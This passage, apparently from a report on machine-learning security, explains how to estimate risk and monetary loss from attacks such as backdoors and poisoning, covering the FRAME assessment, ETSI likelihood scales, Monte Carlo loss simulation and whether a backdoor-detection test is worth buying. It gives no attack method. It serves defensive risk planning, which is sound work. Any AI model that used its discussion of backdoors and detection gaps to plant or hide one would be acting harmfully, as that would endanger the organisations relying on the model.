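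*FRAME* (2025) presents a risk assessment designed specifically for attacks on machine learning. It was tested on six applications, including an email security system and a system that scores customer feedback, and the paper reports that the results agreed strongly with experts' analyses. This agreement is useful to an organisation that has no such expert. It is weaker evidence about the actual risk of backdoors, because the experts have hardly any known attacks outside the laboratory to check their own judgement against.

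### Estimating losses in money

A matrix with three levels of likelihood hides large differences. ETSI gives the value 1 to both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" attacks, so a one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-million chance could end up in the same row. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range of possible losses instead.

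Monte Carlo simulation imitates uncertain events by drawing random numbers. In a typical version, the assessor estimates how likely an attack is in a year and what range of losses it could cause. The computer then simulates thousands of years, drawing at random whether an attack happens in each one and, if it does, how large the loss is. The average yearly loss is the annualised loss expectancy, and the full set of results shows how often a very expensive year occurs.

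Malik and colleagues estimated an annualised loss expectancy of about $1.6 million for a ransomware attack on a machine-learning system, with rare but much larger losses possible. They also tested their method on poisoning, but the $1.6 million figure is for ransomware and is not an estimate of what a backdoor would cost.

The average loss alone can be misleading. A 1 per cent chance of losing $50 million and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1 million both average $500,000 a year. A company could pay for the $1 million loss out of its normal budget, but the $50 million loss might bankrupt it. Unlike a single score from 1 to 9, the simulation shows this difference.

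The first input, the chance that somebody will attempt an attack this year, is hard to estimate. Attack potential ranks attacks by effort but doesn't give that chance, and there are too few known backdoor attacks to estimate it from past cases. If a backdoor would cost a company $10 million and the yearly chance is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the expected yearly loss is anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million. Running more simulations won't narrow that range, because it comes from not knowing the chance of an attack.

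Even a range this wide can be enough to make a decision. A test that catches four out of five backdoors would save between $8,000 and $800,000 a year, assuming attackers don't change their methods to avoid it. If the test costs $5,000 a year, it is worth buying at either end of the range. If it costs $100,000, the company needs a better estimate of the chance of an attack before it can decide.
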